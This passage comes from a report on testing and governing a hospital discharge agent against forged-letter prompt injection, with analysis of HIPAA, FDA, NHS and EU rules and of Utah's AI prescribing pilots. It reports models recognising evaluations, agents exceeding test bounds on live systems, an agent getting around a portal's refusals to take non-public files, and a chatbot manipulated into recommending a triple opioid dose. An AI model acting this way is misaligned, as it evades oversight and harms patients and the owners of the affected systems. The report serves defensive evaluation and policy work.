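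It is better to assess each attack goal separately and set a maximum success rate for each level of harm before the test. The hospital should compare that maximum with the upper end of the interval, not with the observed rate. Version B's 12 dose changes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of 7% to 20%. Version A had no dose changes, but its upper limit is 3.7%. If the hospital's maximum for possibly fatal outcomes is 1%, version A has not passed yet either. To pass, it needs at least 381 dose attacks without a success, while 100 attacks on the appointment may be enough.

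These rates count wrong doses in drafts, which a physician may catch before signing. The hospital can measure how often physicians catch them by giving them a mix of altered and correct drafts without saying which is which. If physicians sign a third of the altered drafts, version B's rate falls from 12% to 4%. Physicians who know they are in a study probably read more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift, so the real reduction may be smaller.

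### Models that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently with real patients than it did in a test if the model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra for strategic deception and sabotage. The model's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. For GPT-5.5, the figure at the lower setting was 27.7%. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and its short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness.

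OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra in place of the original model. Astra showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 9.6% of these runs, so tests drawn from real work seem harder to recognise than purpose-built ones. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the whole improvement. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra already did this.

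All of these tests concern a model's own misbehaviour, and it is less clear how test awareness affects injection results. A model that treats a letter as a possible test might check it more closely for planted text and reject it, though it would have followed the same letter on the ward. It might also follow the letter because it treats the patient as fictional. OpenAI warns that a model can behave carelessly when it mistakes its environment for a toy one. Awareness could therefore lower or raise the measured rate, and the hospital cannot correct for it with a fixed allowance.

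The hospital can make its test harder for the model to recognize. A chart for "Test Patient One" with three notes and one strange letter is an obvious test. Fictional charts should have the length, abbreviations and clutter of real ones, and most should contain no attack. If the vendor makes the model's reasoning available, testers can also compare runs in which it mentions a test with runs in which it does not. These steps are unnecessary when a tester uses the agent's credential to request another patient's chart directly, because the EHR applies the same rule whether or not the model's reasoning mentions a test.

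### Tests that reach real systems

An agent may act on systems outside the test while it is being tested. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that Claude models took on live websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. In some cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In others, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

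A month earlier, Anthropic had reported more serious cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An initial search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents and missed the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

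The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default. In both sets of hacking exercises, the testers had turned off the safeguards that normally limit what the model will do. A discharge agent also has a much tamer task, but a model can submit a form or get around a restriction outside a hacking exercise too.

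These incidents also affect what a result means. If the agent can reach real systems, the testers no longer control the conditions, and a success may depend on a website that later changes. In a hospital, the harm could be immediate, because a forged letter in a test might lead the agent to send an order to a real pharmacy or message a real family doctor about an invented patient.

Instructions alone are not enough to keep an agent inside the test. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs with a more explicit ban. The hospital therefore needs a separate copy of the EHR, credentials that do not work on the live system, and a network that blocks every destination outside the test. Before starting the agent, testers should try to reach the live EHR, the fax gateway and the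 internet from the test machine. Tools that send messages can deliver them to a program that records each one and returns a plausible reply.

Isolating a test from real systems can make it easier for an agent to recognise as a test. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the entire environment, so nothing Astra did could affect a real system. According to OpenAI's account of the same work, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted its inaccuracies. AISI could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour. A hospital can make its test more realistic by running a real copy of its EHR with fictional patients and simulating only the outside world.

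## What laws and accreditors require

Most laws that apply to a hospital's AI agent require the hospital or its supplier to assess risks, but let them choose the tests. A government can penalise a hospital or supplier that breaks a law, an accreditor can refuse accreditation, and a buyer can refuse a contract. Guidance such as the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guides is voluntary, even where it uses the word "must".

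### The HIPAA Security Rule

The main US law on the security of electronic patient data is the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It binds health plans, most healthcare providers and their "business associates", the suppliers that handle patient data for them. Both the hospital and the discharge agent's vendor must therefore comply.

The rule's current text, the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, requires a hospital to make an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to patient data and reduce them to a reasonable level. The hospital must also protect the data against threats it can reasonably anticipate, and re-evaluate its security when its operations change, as they surely do when it gives an agent access to charts.

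The rule allows only "persons or software programs" with access rights to reach patient data, so it already covers an agent's account. The hospital must also give each user a unique identifier, record activity in its systems and review those records regularly. If the agent works under a physician's login, the records will not show whether the agent or the physician opened a chart. The contract must require the vendor to report security incidents it becomes aware of. The definition of an incident includes attempts, so a failed attempt to export a chart using a forged letter probably counts.

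The rule protects information more clearly than it protects patients. An exported chart clearly breaches confidentiality, but a wrong dose is harder to classify. The rule defines integrity as data not having been altered "in an unauthorized manner", and the hospital authorised the agent to draft orders. A regulator could argue that the forger had no such authority, but the definition leaves this unresolved.

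### The delayed amendments

In January 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a proposal to make the rule much more specific. The *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity* would require hospitals to have a penetration test at least once a year, in which testers try to break into a system with permission. Hospitals would also have to scan for known weaknesses every six months and keep an inventory of their technology. Each year, suppliers would have to give hospitals an expert's written analysis of the suppliers' technical safeguards.

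None of this was in force in early December 2026. The EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) reports that HHS had aimed to finish the amendments in May 2026 but moved them to its list of long-term actions, with a target of July 2027. HHS had received more than 4,700 comments, many of them objecting to the cost or to the 180-day deadline for most requirements. The association represents EHR developers, so its members would bear some of that cost. It estimated more than 12,700 hours of work for a single developer. In November it still thought either a final rule or a new proposal was possible.

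HHS did finalise a different HIPAA rule in November 2026. It changes the Privacy Rule to support the coordination of care and strengthen patients' rights to their information (Alder, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, 2026). A vendor that advertises compliance with "the new HIPAA rule" does not necessarily meet the proposed security requirements.

Even the proposed amendments might not lead to a test for prompt injection. A tester could probably complete the yearly penetration test by attacking only the network and the login page, without giving the agent a document to read. The AI section of *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) discusses phishing, malicious code and models that reveal their training data, but not instructions hidden in documents. HHS also asked the public whether any technology could harm patient data in ways the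 Security Rule could not mitigate without changes.

### When an agent is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. Its cybersecurity requirements apply to the manufacturer, not the hospital. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer that applies to sell a device able to connect to the internet must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale. It must also list the device's software components and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The statute does not require a specific test, but FDA guidance recommends threat modelling and penetration testing. A manufacturer that left them out would probably have to answer questions from the FDA before it could sell the device.

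None of these duties apply if the agent is not a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA updated its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
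- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The discharge summary probably falls outside device law. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has previously treated some documentation functions as administrative support, but that the agency's view of the full range of such tools remains unclear.

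The anticoagulant order is closer to the limit of the exclusion. The agent proposes a single dose. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other criteria, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. But a draft order that needs only a signature goes further than a recommendation. The vendor would have a stronger case for the exclusion if the physician saw the current kidney result and the guideline passage beside the draft. If the hospital let the agent send dosing advice to the patient's daughter, the exclusion would probably not apply, because software for patients and caregivers is generally a device, according to the training provider CITI Program.

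An agent that stays outside device law avoids the FDA's security review before sale, so the vendor has a commercial reason to keep it there. A hospital should ask which functions the vendor considers devices and why.

The FDA has begun to consider agents specifically. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no requirements. The paper would rate risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked about agents that take multiple steps autonomously and use external tools. The agency also asked how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's language model.

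The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which AI functions are devices, and formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA has, however, listed AI among its guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, as Taylor reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). It also has more than 500 comments to review, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

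### The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI

The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals. Accreditation is optional, but Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts it as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions for payment. Few hospitals can therefore ignore the commission's standards.

The commission's work on AI is less binding. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, risk and bias assessment, staff training and voluntary reporting of safety events. The two organisations planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification.

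The guidance is not an accreditation standard, so a hospital does not lose accreditation merely for ignoring it. It recommends familiar security measures such as encryption, access limits and regular assessments. A hospital could follow all of this advice and still not know whether a forged letter changes the agent's draft orders.

### England's clinical safety standards

England's rules for health IT focus first on harm to patients. DCB0129 binds suppliers, and DCB0160 binds the organisations that use the systems. Both standards have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012.

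Under DCB0129, the supplier lists the ways its product could harm a patient in a hazard log, rates each hazard and records the controls. It then writes a clinical safety case report setting out the evidence that the product is acceptably safe. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training, oversees the work. DCB0160 requires the hospital to do the same for its own configuration, and to revisit the work when the system changes. A supplier's safety case for an agent without memory would therefore not be enough for a hospital that switches memory on.

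A wrong anticoagulant dose belongs in the hazard log, whether it came from a forged letter, an outdated letter or a model error. The standards do not require an injection test, but the clinical safety officer has to judge whether the controls reduce the hazard enough. That would be hard to judge for forged letters without testing the agent on some.

NHS organisations require a digital product to meet the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) before they buy it. The criteria cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability and usability. On the form introduced in 2021, suppliers summarise an external penetration test from the previous 12 months that covers the OWASP Top 10. That list is for web applications, and OWASP has newer, separate lists for language models and agents, so a supplier can pass the test without anyone having attacked the model.

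NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes relies largely on these existing rules. It tells hospitals to use products that meet the clinical safety standards and DTAC, and says a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device. Guidance from the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), suggests that an agent that calculates a dose is also likely to be a device. If a product is a device, its vendor also has duties under UK device law. In October 2026, officials from the MHRA and the FDA were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

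### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing attacks on a model. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to protect them, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. The Act does not use the term "prompt injection", but a forged letter fits the second description well. Hospitals that use high-risk systems will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign human oversight and keep logs.

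An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the discharge agent because it proposes doses.

In the meantime, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to manage information security risks and to verify and validate their software. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs review by an independent body before sale. Hospitals have their own duties under the national laws that implement NIS2, the EU's directive on network and information security. Larger healthcare providers must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and check that their measures work. They must also report significant incidents, with an early warning due within 24 hours.

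Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. This requirement concerns large-scale risks from the model itself. Developers do not have to test what the model does with a particular hospital's letters and tools.

| Instrument | Force | Who must comply | Agents or injection named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Law | Providers, health plans and their suppliers | Neither, but it covers "software programs" |
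| Proposed HIPAA amendments | None yet | The same | AI tools in the accompanying discussion, not injection |
| FDA section 524B | Law | Manufacturers of connected devices | Neither |
| FDA discussion paper | None | Nobody | Agents |
| Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary | Nobody | AI in general |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Law | Suppliers and care organisations | Neither |
| DTAC, 2021 form | Condition of purchase | Suppliers to the NHS | Neither |
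| NHS guidance on scribes | Guidance that points to binding rules | NHS organisations, through those rules | Scribes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law from 2027 or 2028 | Suppliers and users | Manipulated inputs |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Law | Manufacturers | Neither |
| NIS2 | National laws | Larger healthcare providers | Neither |

### The discharge agent in the United States and England

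Suppose a US hospital and an English one buy the same discharge agent, with its memory switched on. For the table, also suppose that the FDA does not regulate the agent as a device.

| Evidence | US hospital | English hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Written risk assessment | Compulsory, for patient data | Compulsory, for harm to patients |
| Supplier's clinical safety case | Not required | Compulsory |
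| Limits on access to charts | Compulsory, with no set test | Compulsory under data protection law, with no set test |
| Penetration test of the product | Not named in current law | Condition of purchase |
| Forged letters that try to export a chart | Not named | Not named |
| Forged letters that try to change a dose | Not named | Not named |
| Two-session memory test | Not named | Not named |
| New assessment after a significant change | Compulsory | Compulsory |

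The American assessment is more likely to identify excessive access, because HIPAA requires the hospital to consider who can reach patient data, while the English one is more likely to address a wrong dose. But either hospital could complete its required paperwork without measuring how often an attack using a forged letter succeeds.

If the FDA treated the dose function as a device, the US vendor would have to submit security evidence before selling it. The hospital's duties under HIPAA would stay the same.

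### Is there a regulatory gap?

Abtahi and colleagues write that clinical validation and regulation rarely require adversarial robustness testing, in which someone deliberately tries to make an AI system fail. They give no source for this, and their paper is about poisoned training data, but the claim also holds for prompt injection under the US and English rules. It is weaker for security testing in general, since NHS buyers ask for a penetration test and the FDA expects security evidence for connected devices.

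One argument against a separate mandate is that the duty to analyse risks already covers injection. Similarly, HHS expects a hospital to include AI tools in its existing risk analysis and consider how much patient data each tool can access, who receives that data and who sees the output. OWASP, NIST and the six cyber security agencies have all warned about injection, so a hospital would struggle to argue that it could not reasonably have anticipated a forged letter.

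HIPAA requires hospitals to assess security risks accurately and thoroughly, but this doesn't ensure that they test an agent rigorously. One hospital might write "prompt injection: medium risk, vendor filter in place", while another runs 400 forged letters and records each result. Both could describe their work as accurate and thorough. HIPAA does not require either to show its analysis to a regulator before the agent goes live, so a weak analysis may be discovered only after a breach.

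The Security Rule is deliberately vague because it has to suit a two-doctor practice as well as a large hospital, and because a fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date. But official guidance also goes out of date. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) points out that a federal programme whose publications HHS accepts as recognised security practices last updated its main publications in 2023, before most hospitals had considered agents. A law could avoid both problems by requiring tests with current attacks and a record of the results, without listing the attacks.

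Hospitals that build their own agents face a further difficulty because no outside manufacturer prepares these agents for sale. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should write a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both regulating these systems as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. In England, a hospital that builds its own agent takes on the supplier's duties under DCB0129 as well as its own under DCB0160.

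## How much access to grant, and when to withdraw it

Even a hospital that meets every legal duty still has to decide what the discharge agent's account may do. The argument for strict limits has three premises: no current defence reliably stops prompt injection, an agent that does clinical work has to read text that outsiders can influence, and an agent's permissions limit the actions an attack can cause. If all three are true, the hospital should set the agent's access by the worst action someone could make it take, however well it usually behaves.

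The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies accept most of this. They write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce, and that strong controls on its input only partially reduce common risks. But each premise has exceptions that affect how much access a hospital should grant.

### Testing the three premises

The first premise is getting weaker as models improve. GPT-6 Astra followed only 0.21% of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's own test. If such rates keep falling, a rule based on the worst case could deny patients a useful service because of an attack that almost never works. Hospitals don't apply such a rule to their staff. They let nurses open the chart of every patient on their ward, even though a forged letter can fool a nurse.

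This objection is convincing for mild, reversible harms. If the worst a forged letter can do is move a follow-up appointment, a low measured rate is a good reason to let the agent book appointments. The objection is much less convincing for a dose that could kill, because an attacker can keep trying and use attacks the testers never thought of. The comparison with nurses is also limited, because every ward that uses the discharge agent relies on the same model. A letter that works on one ward will probably work on the others, whereas a letter that fools one nurse may not fool the next. Hospitals also restrict staff where a single mistake could be fatal, for example by having two people check certain drugs.

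The second premise is true of the discharge agent but not of every hospital agent. An agent that reorders dressings from stock counts reads only numbers, so the hospital can safely give it more freedom within its budget.

The third premise holds only if the software that enforces the permissions has no gaps. Brinsa describes an OpenAI research agent that was studying Australian spending on medicines in June 2026. A government statistics portal kept refusing its requests, so the agent found another way in and retrieved non-public files. The government agency involved says the agent also wrote records to an internal server. Nobody had told the agent to break in. A hospital should therefore test the limits it sets on an agent, assuming the agent may look for ways around them.

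Permissions also do not limit what a clinician does after reading the agent's output. Suppose the discharge agent can only read charts and write summaries. A forged letter leads it to state that the full dose of the anticoagulant is appropriate for the patient's kidney function, and the physician enters the order herself. The EHR log shows an ordinary physician order. The "worst action" therefore has to include whatever a clinician would reasonably do based on the agent's output. Read-only access still helps, because each wrong order requires a physician to believe the summary, whereas an agent that could submit orders might change forty of them before anyone noticed.

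For the discharge agent, this reasoning leads to the following limits.

| Access requested | Worst credible result of a forged letter | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the chart of the patient being discharged | The physician relies on a false summary | Grant, and show the source of each important claim |
| Read every chart | Other patients' information ends up in drafts or leaves the hospital | Refuse |
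| Draft orders | The physician signs a wrong dose | Grant, and show current results from the laboratory beside the draft |
| Submit orders | The patient receives a wrong dose that no physician has seen | Refuse |
| Book follow-up appointments | A check happens late | Grant after a trial, with a daily list for the ward clerk |
| Send free text to patients | A patient follows dangerous advice sent in the hospital's name | Require approval for each message |

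If the hospital refuses the agent access and physicians have to prepare every discharge by hand, some patients will wait longer for a bed, and tired physicians will make copying errors of their own. The hospital should compare the agent with this manual process, not with a perfect discharge.

### Six principles for agents

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide, published in June 2026, sets out six principles for agents.

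| Principle | What it requires | Application to the discharge agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege action scope | Only the tools, data and actions the agent's purpose requires, with technical enforcement | It can draft orders but not submit them |
| Human authorisation gates | A person's approval before any consequential action | The physician signs each order |
| Action logging | A tamper-resistant record of each action, the data involved, the trigger and the person who authorised the agent | Investigators can connect a draft order to the letter behind it |
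| Containment | A way to interrupt a sequence of actions, hold whatever is pending and preserve evidence | Staff can stop the agent halfway through a discharge |
| Multi-agent governance | Assessment of how agents behave together | It cannot get psychiatric notes by asking another agent |
| No self-modification | Human approval, through change control, before the agent's instructions, tools or settings change | It cannot give itself a messaging tool |

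The sixth principle is difficult to apply to long-term memory. If the agent saves a procedure for discharging patients on anticoagulants and follows it next time, it has in effect written itself a new instruction. A hospital that applies the principle strictly would have a person approve each saved procedure. In a technical appendix, the Council recommends agents that keep nothing between sessions as one defence against reusing patient data in unrelated work.

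### Autonomy levels and risk tiers

The guide also has five levels of autonomy, modelled on those for self-driving vehicles. At Level 1, the AI only assists, as a spell checker does. At Level 2, it carries out complex tasks, but a person has to approve its actions. At Level 3, it acts within set bounds while a person supervises and can step in. At Level 4, it acts independently and refers only exceptional cases to people. Level 5 has no human oversight, and the Council considers it theoretical in clinical care.

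An agent that takes clinical actions by itself is at least Level 3, even if someone reviews them afterwards, because the review comes too late to prevent them. The discharge agent is at Level 2 when it drafts an order, but saving notes to memory without approval would be closer to Level 3. A hospital should therefore assign a level to each function rather than to the whole product.

The approval gates depend on the agent's risk tier. The Council's suggested scoring template gives 0 to 3 points each for impact on patient safety, influence over clinical decisions, autonomy, sensitivity of data, and risk of bias. A total of 0 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 high, and 13 to 15 critical.

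The discharge agent might get 6 points before its impact on safety is scored: 2 for shaping decisions, 1 for Level 2 autonomy, 2 for using identifiable patient data and 1 for possible bias. The agent is medium risk, with a total of 8, if the assessor rates its safety impact as moderate (2 points), but high risk, with a total of 9, if the assessor rates the impact as high and direct (3 points). The technical appendix uses descriptions instead of scores, and its critical tier covers "clinical agents, direct patient impact", which could also describe this agent.

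None of the five scores accounts for the agent's tools, so adding a messaging tool could leave the total unchanged, even though the guide warns that tools add to the danger. It is safer to set the tier by the worst action the agent could take, then use the score only to raise it.

### Approval gates and the medium-risk exception

The Council lists actions that should need a person's approval "at minimum":

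- changing the patient's record
- submitting clinical orders
- changing a treatment plan
- communicating with patients or their representatives
- opening records beyond the immediate clinical context
- making financial transactions or submitting bills
- doing anything irreversible or hard to reverse

How much approval an agent needs depends on its risk tier. Critical-risk agents need approval for every consequential action. High-risk agents need approval for categories of consequential actions, with a log of each action. Medium-risk agents may carry out "pre-approved routine actions" automatically, with periodic human review.

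These two parts of the guide conflict. Suppose a medium-risk agent sends appointment reminders. The list requires a person to approve each reminder because it is communication with a patient, but the medium tier allows the agent to send it automatically because it is a very routine action.

One way to reconcile them is to read the exception for "routine" actions as letting a person approve a type of action once, in advance. This is more plausible than reading "routine" as covering only actions that are not on the list, because those actions never needed approval and the exception would have no purpose. The wording also supports advance approval, since the exception comes in a sentence about how finely to apply the gates. However, the technical appendix requires "human authorization for record modification" at medium risk without explaining whether advance approval is enough.

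Advance approval is reasonable if the person approving can foresee everything the agent could do with it. For a reminder, ordinary software can take the phone number and appointment time from the EHR and insert them in a fixed sentence. At worst, a forged letter could then trigger an unnecessary reminder. If the agent writes the message itself, nobody can know in advance what it will say, so a person should read each one before it is sent. By the same test, the agent may automatically file a scanned letter under a document type that staff can correct, but it should not change the allergy list without review.

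### Low-risk tasks and what hospitals actually do

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Hospitals are planning or running agents for scheduling, prior authorisation (getting an insurer to agree before treatment that it will pay), patient flow and discharge planning, all of which involve patients' information.

Many of these agents also have more access than you would expect from their tasks. Brinsa reports that 35% of the organisations in Imprivata's survey run agents under clinicians' delegated identities, 46% combine delegated identities with service accounts, and only 16% use service accounts alone. An agent with all of a physician's permissions can do anything the physician can do in the EHR, even if its job is to book appointments.

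The agencies' caution is justified because tests of agents are immature and a hospital cannot reverse a fatal bleed. The agencies also recommend considering other solutions for repetitive work, including getting rid of low-value processes, which may be simpler than using an agent. If staff have to enter the same medication list three times in the discharge paperwork, removing two of the copies would save time without giving anyone new access.

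Taken literally, the advice would rule out almost every useful agent in a hospital, because nearly all hospital work involves sensitive data. The agencies wrote for critical infrastructure and defence in general, and did not compare agents with the errors and delays of current care. Reading sensitive data can be fairly safe if the agent can open only one chart and cannot send the data out.

Hospitals have more reason to depart from the "non-sensitive" part of the advice than from the "low-risk" part, because the discharge agent has to read charts to work but doesn't have to submit orders. The agencies also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones on its own, and a hospital can adopt these whatever it decides about sensitive data.

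### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Approval gates protect patients only if reviewers notice mistakes. The Council's guide lists four problems the FDA considers when it evaluates automated devices. People may rely on the output without checking it (automation bias), become less vigilant, lose track of the patient's condition, or lose skills they no longer practise.

Experiments with clinicians show that automation bias can be large. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

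Explaining an AI's predictions may not do much to help clinicians catch its errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave written cases to 457 clinicians. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

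The two experiments show that a hospital should not assume a signature means someone has checked the draft. Their percentages do not give a miss rate for discharge orders, because both used AI that classified images and neither involved an attacker or an agent's draft order. An attacker can also pick a wrong dose that looks plausible, whereas random errors often look implausible.

Evidence on approval fatigue comes mainly from older software. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were correct because the alerts were irrelevant to the patient. But clinicians who routinely dismiss irrelevant alerts may also dismiss important ones, and requests to approve an agent's actions could have the same effect.

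The number of approval requests therefore matters. Suppose a ward discharges 20 patients a day and the agent makes 27 tool calls for each. Approving every call would mean 540 requests a day, or 90 minutes of work at ten seconds each. If only three actions per discharge need approval, the total falls to 60 requests and ten minutes. Physicians will probably read those 60 more carefully, but software has to enforce the limits on the other 480 calls.

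The approval screen should also show the exact order that the EHR will carry out. If it shows only the agent's summary, a planted claim can mislead both the agent and the physician.

Hospitals can track how often physicians change or reject drafts, as the Council suggests. A falling rejection rate could mean that the agent has improved or that physicians have stopped reading the drafts. Repeating the exercise with altered drafts for fictional patients would show which explanation is correct.

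### Staged release in Utah

Two pilots in Utah show how a regulator can reduce human review in stages. The first allows Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions with AI under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The second pilot, which began in October 2026, lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the second pilot's stages.

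| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A physician reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

On the Council's scale, each pilot starts at Level 2 and moves to Level 3 when review comes after the prescription. The final stage is close to Level 4.

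Doctronic's system also has limits that do not depend on review. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the old label or bottle, then queries Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If one exists with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over. Checking the patient's evidence against a separate source protects against an old or altered label.

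Limiting the system to renewals still leaves some clinical risk. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the list at 191 drugs, and the agreement's list includes the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. For someone like the discharge patient, whose kidney function has declined since spring, an unchanged renewal could be the wrong dose. The agreement requires the AI to ask about recent medical events and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests, so the system's safety depends partly on accurate answers.

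The stages also provide less evidence than their patient counts suggest. By the formula for tests with no failures, if physicians found no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. If they found none among 250, the upper limit would be 1.5%. The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often the AI and the physician agree, but sets no numerical pass mark.

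More importantly, the counts measure performance with ordinary patients, few or none of whom are trying to manipulate the system. An attacker can wait for the final stage, when reviewers check only a sample of renewals. If they check a random 5%, they have a 40% chance of seeing at least one of ten improper renewals, and if they check 10%, the chance is 65%. By the time they do, the patients may already have the drugs. Security testing therefore has to come before staged release.

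The agreement's cybersecurity clause covers data leaks, separate test and live environments, server capacity and software integrity. It does not specifically require anyone to test the model by attacking it.

#### The published security test

Researchers at the security firm Mindgard gave Doctronic's public chatbot false regulatory information and got it to recommend triple the usual dose of an opioid and repeat false claims about vaccines, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). They first reported the flaws on 23 January 2026. Doctronic's support system closed the report twice, and the researchers told Axios in March that the flaws remained.

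The researchers did not test the version of Doctronic's AI used in Utah's pilot. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) reports that both Doctronic and the state quickly pointed this out. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Axios that the company's programmes exclude controlled substances whatever appears in a conversation, and that the Utah programme has further eligibility and protocol checks.

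If ordinary software enforces the drug list, his answer is good for opioids, because a manipulated model still could not renew them. It is less reassuring for the drugs on the list, because the test did not show whether false information could cause the pilot system to renew one that the patient should stop taking. Finding out would require testing the pilot system itself.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician reviewing every renewal. Physicians would start reviewing renewals soon after issue, rather than before, only once the first phase had shown consistent safety. They would move to reviewing random samples only if the system also proved safe in the second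 phase. The response does not list attack tests among these conditions. The state requires monthly reports and can cancel the agreement at any time.

Outside commentators disagree about Utah's pilot. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in JAMA Health Forum, calls it a measured step with meaningful safeguards and notes that cost and clinician shortages can keep patients from getting renewals. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls it a flawed regulatory playbook. The Next Web accepts that there is a real case for AI renewals but argues that the FDA should set the rules. A hospital could use Utah's stages for its own agent, but it should also set the pass marks before the agent handles its first patient and require new attack tests before each reduction in review.

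### What ends an approval

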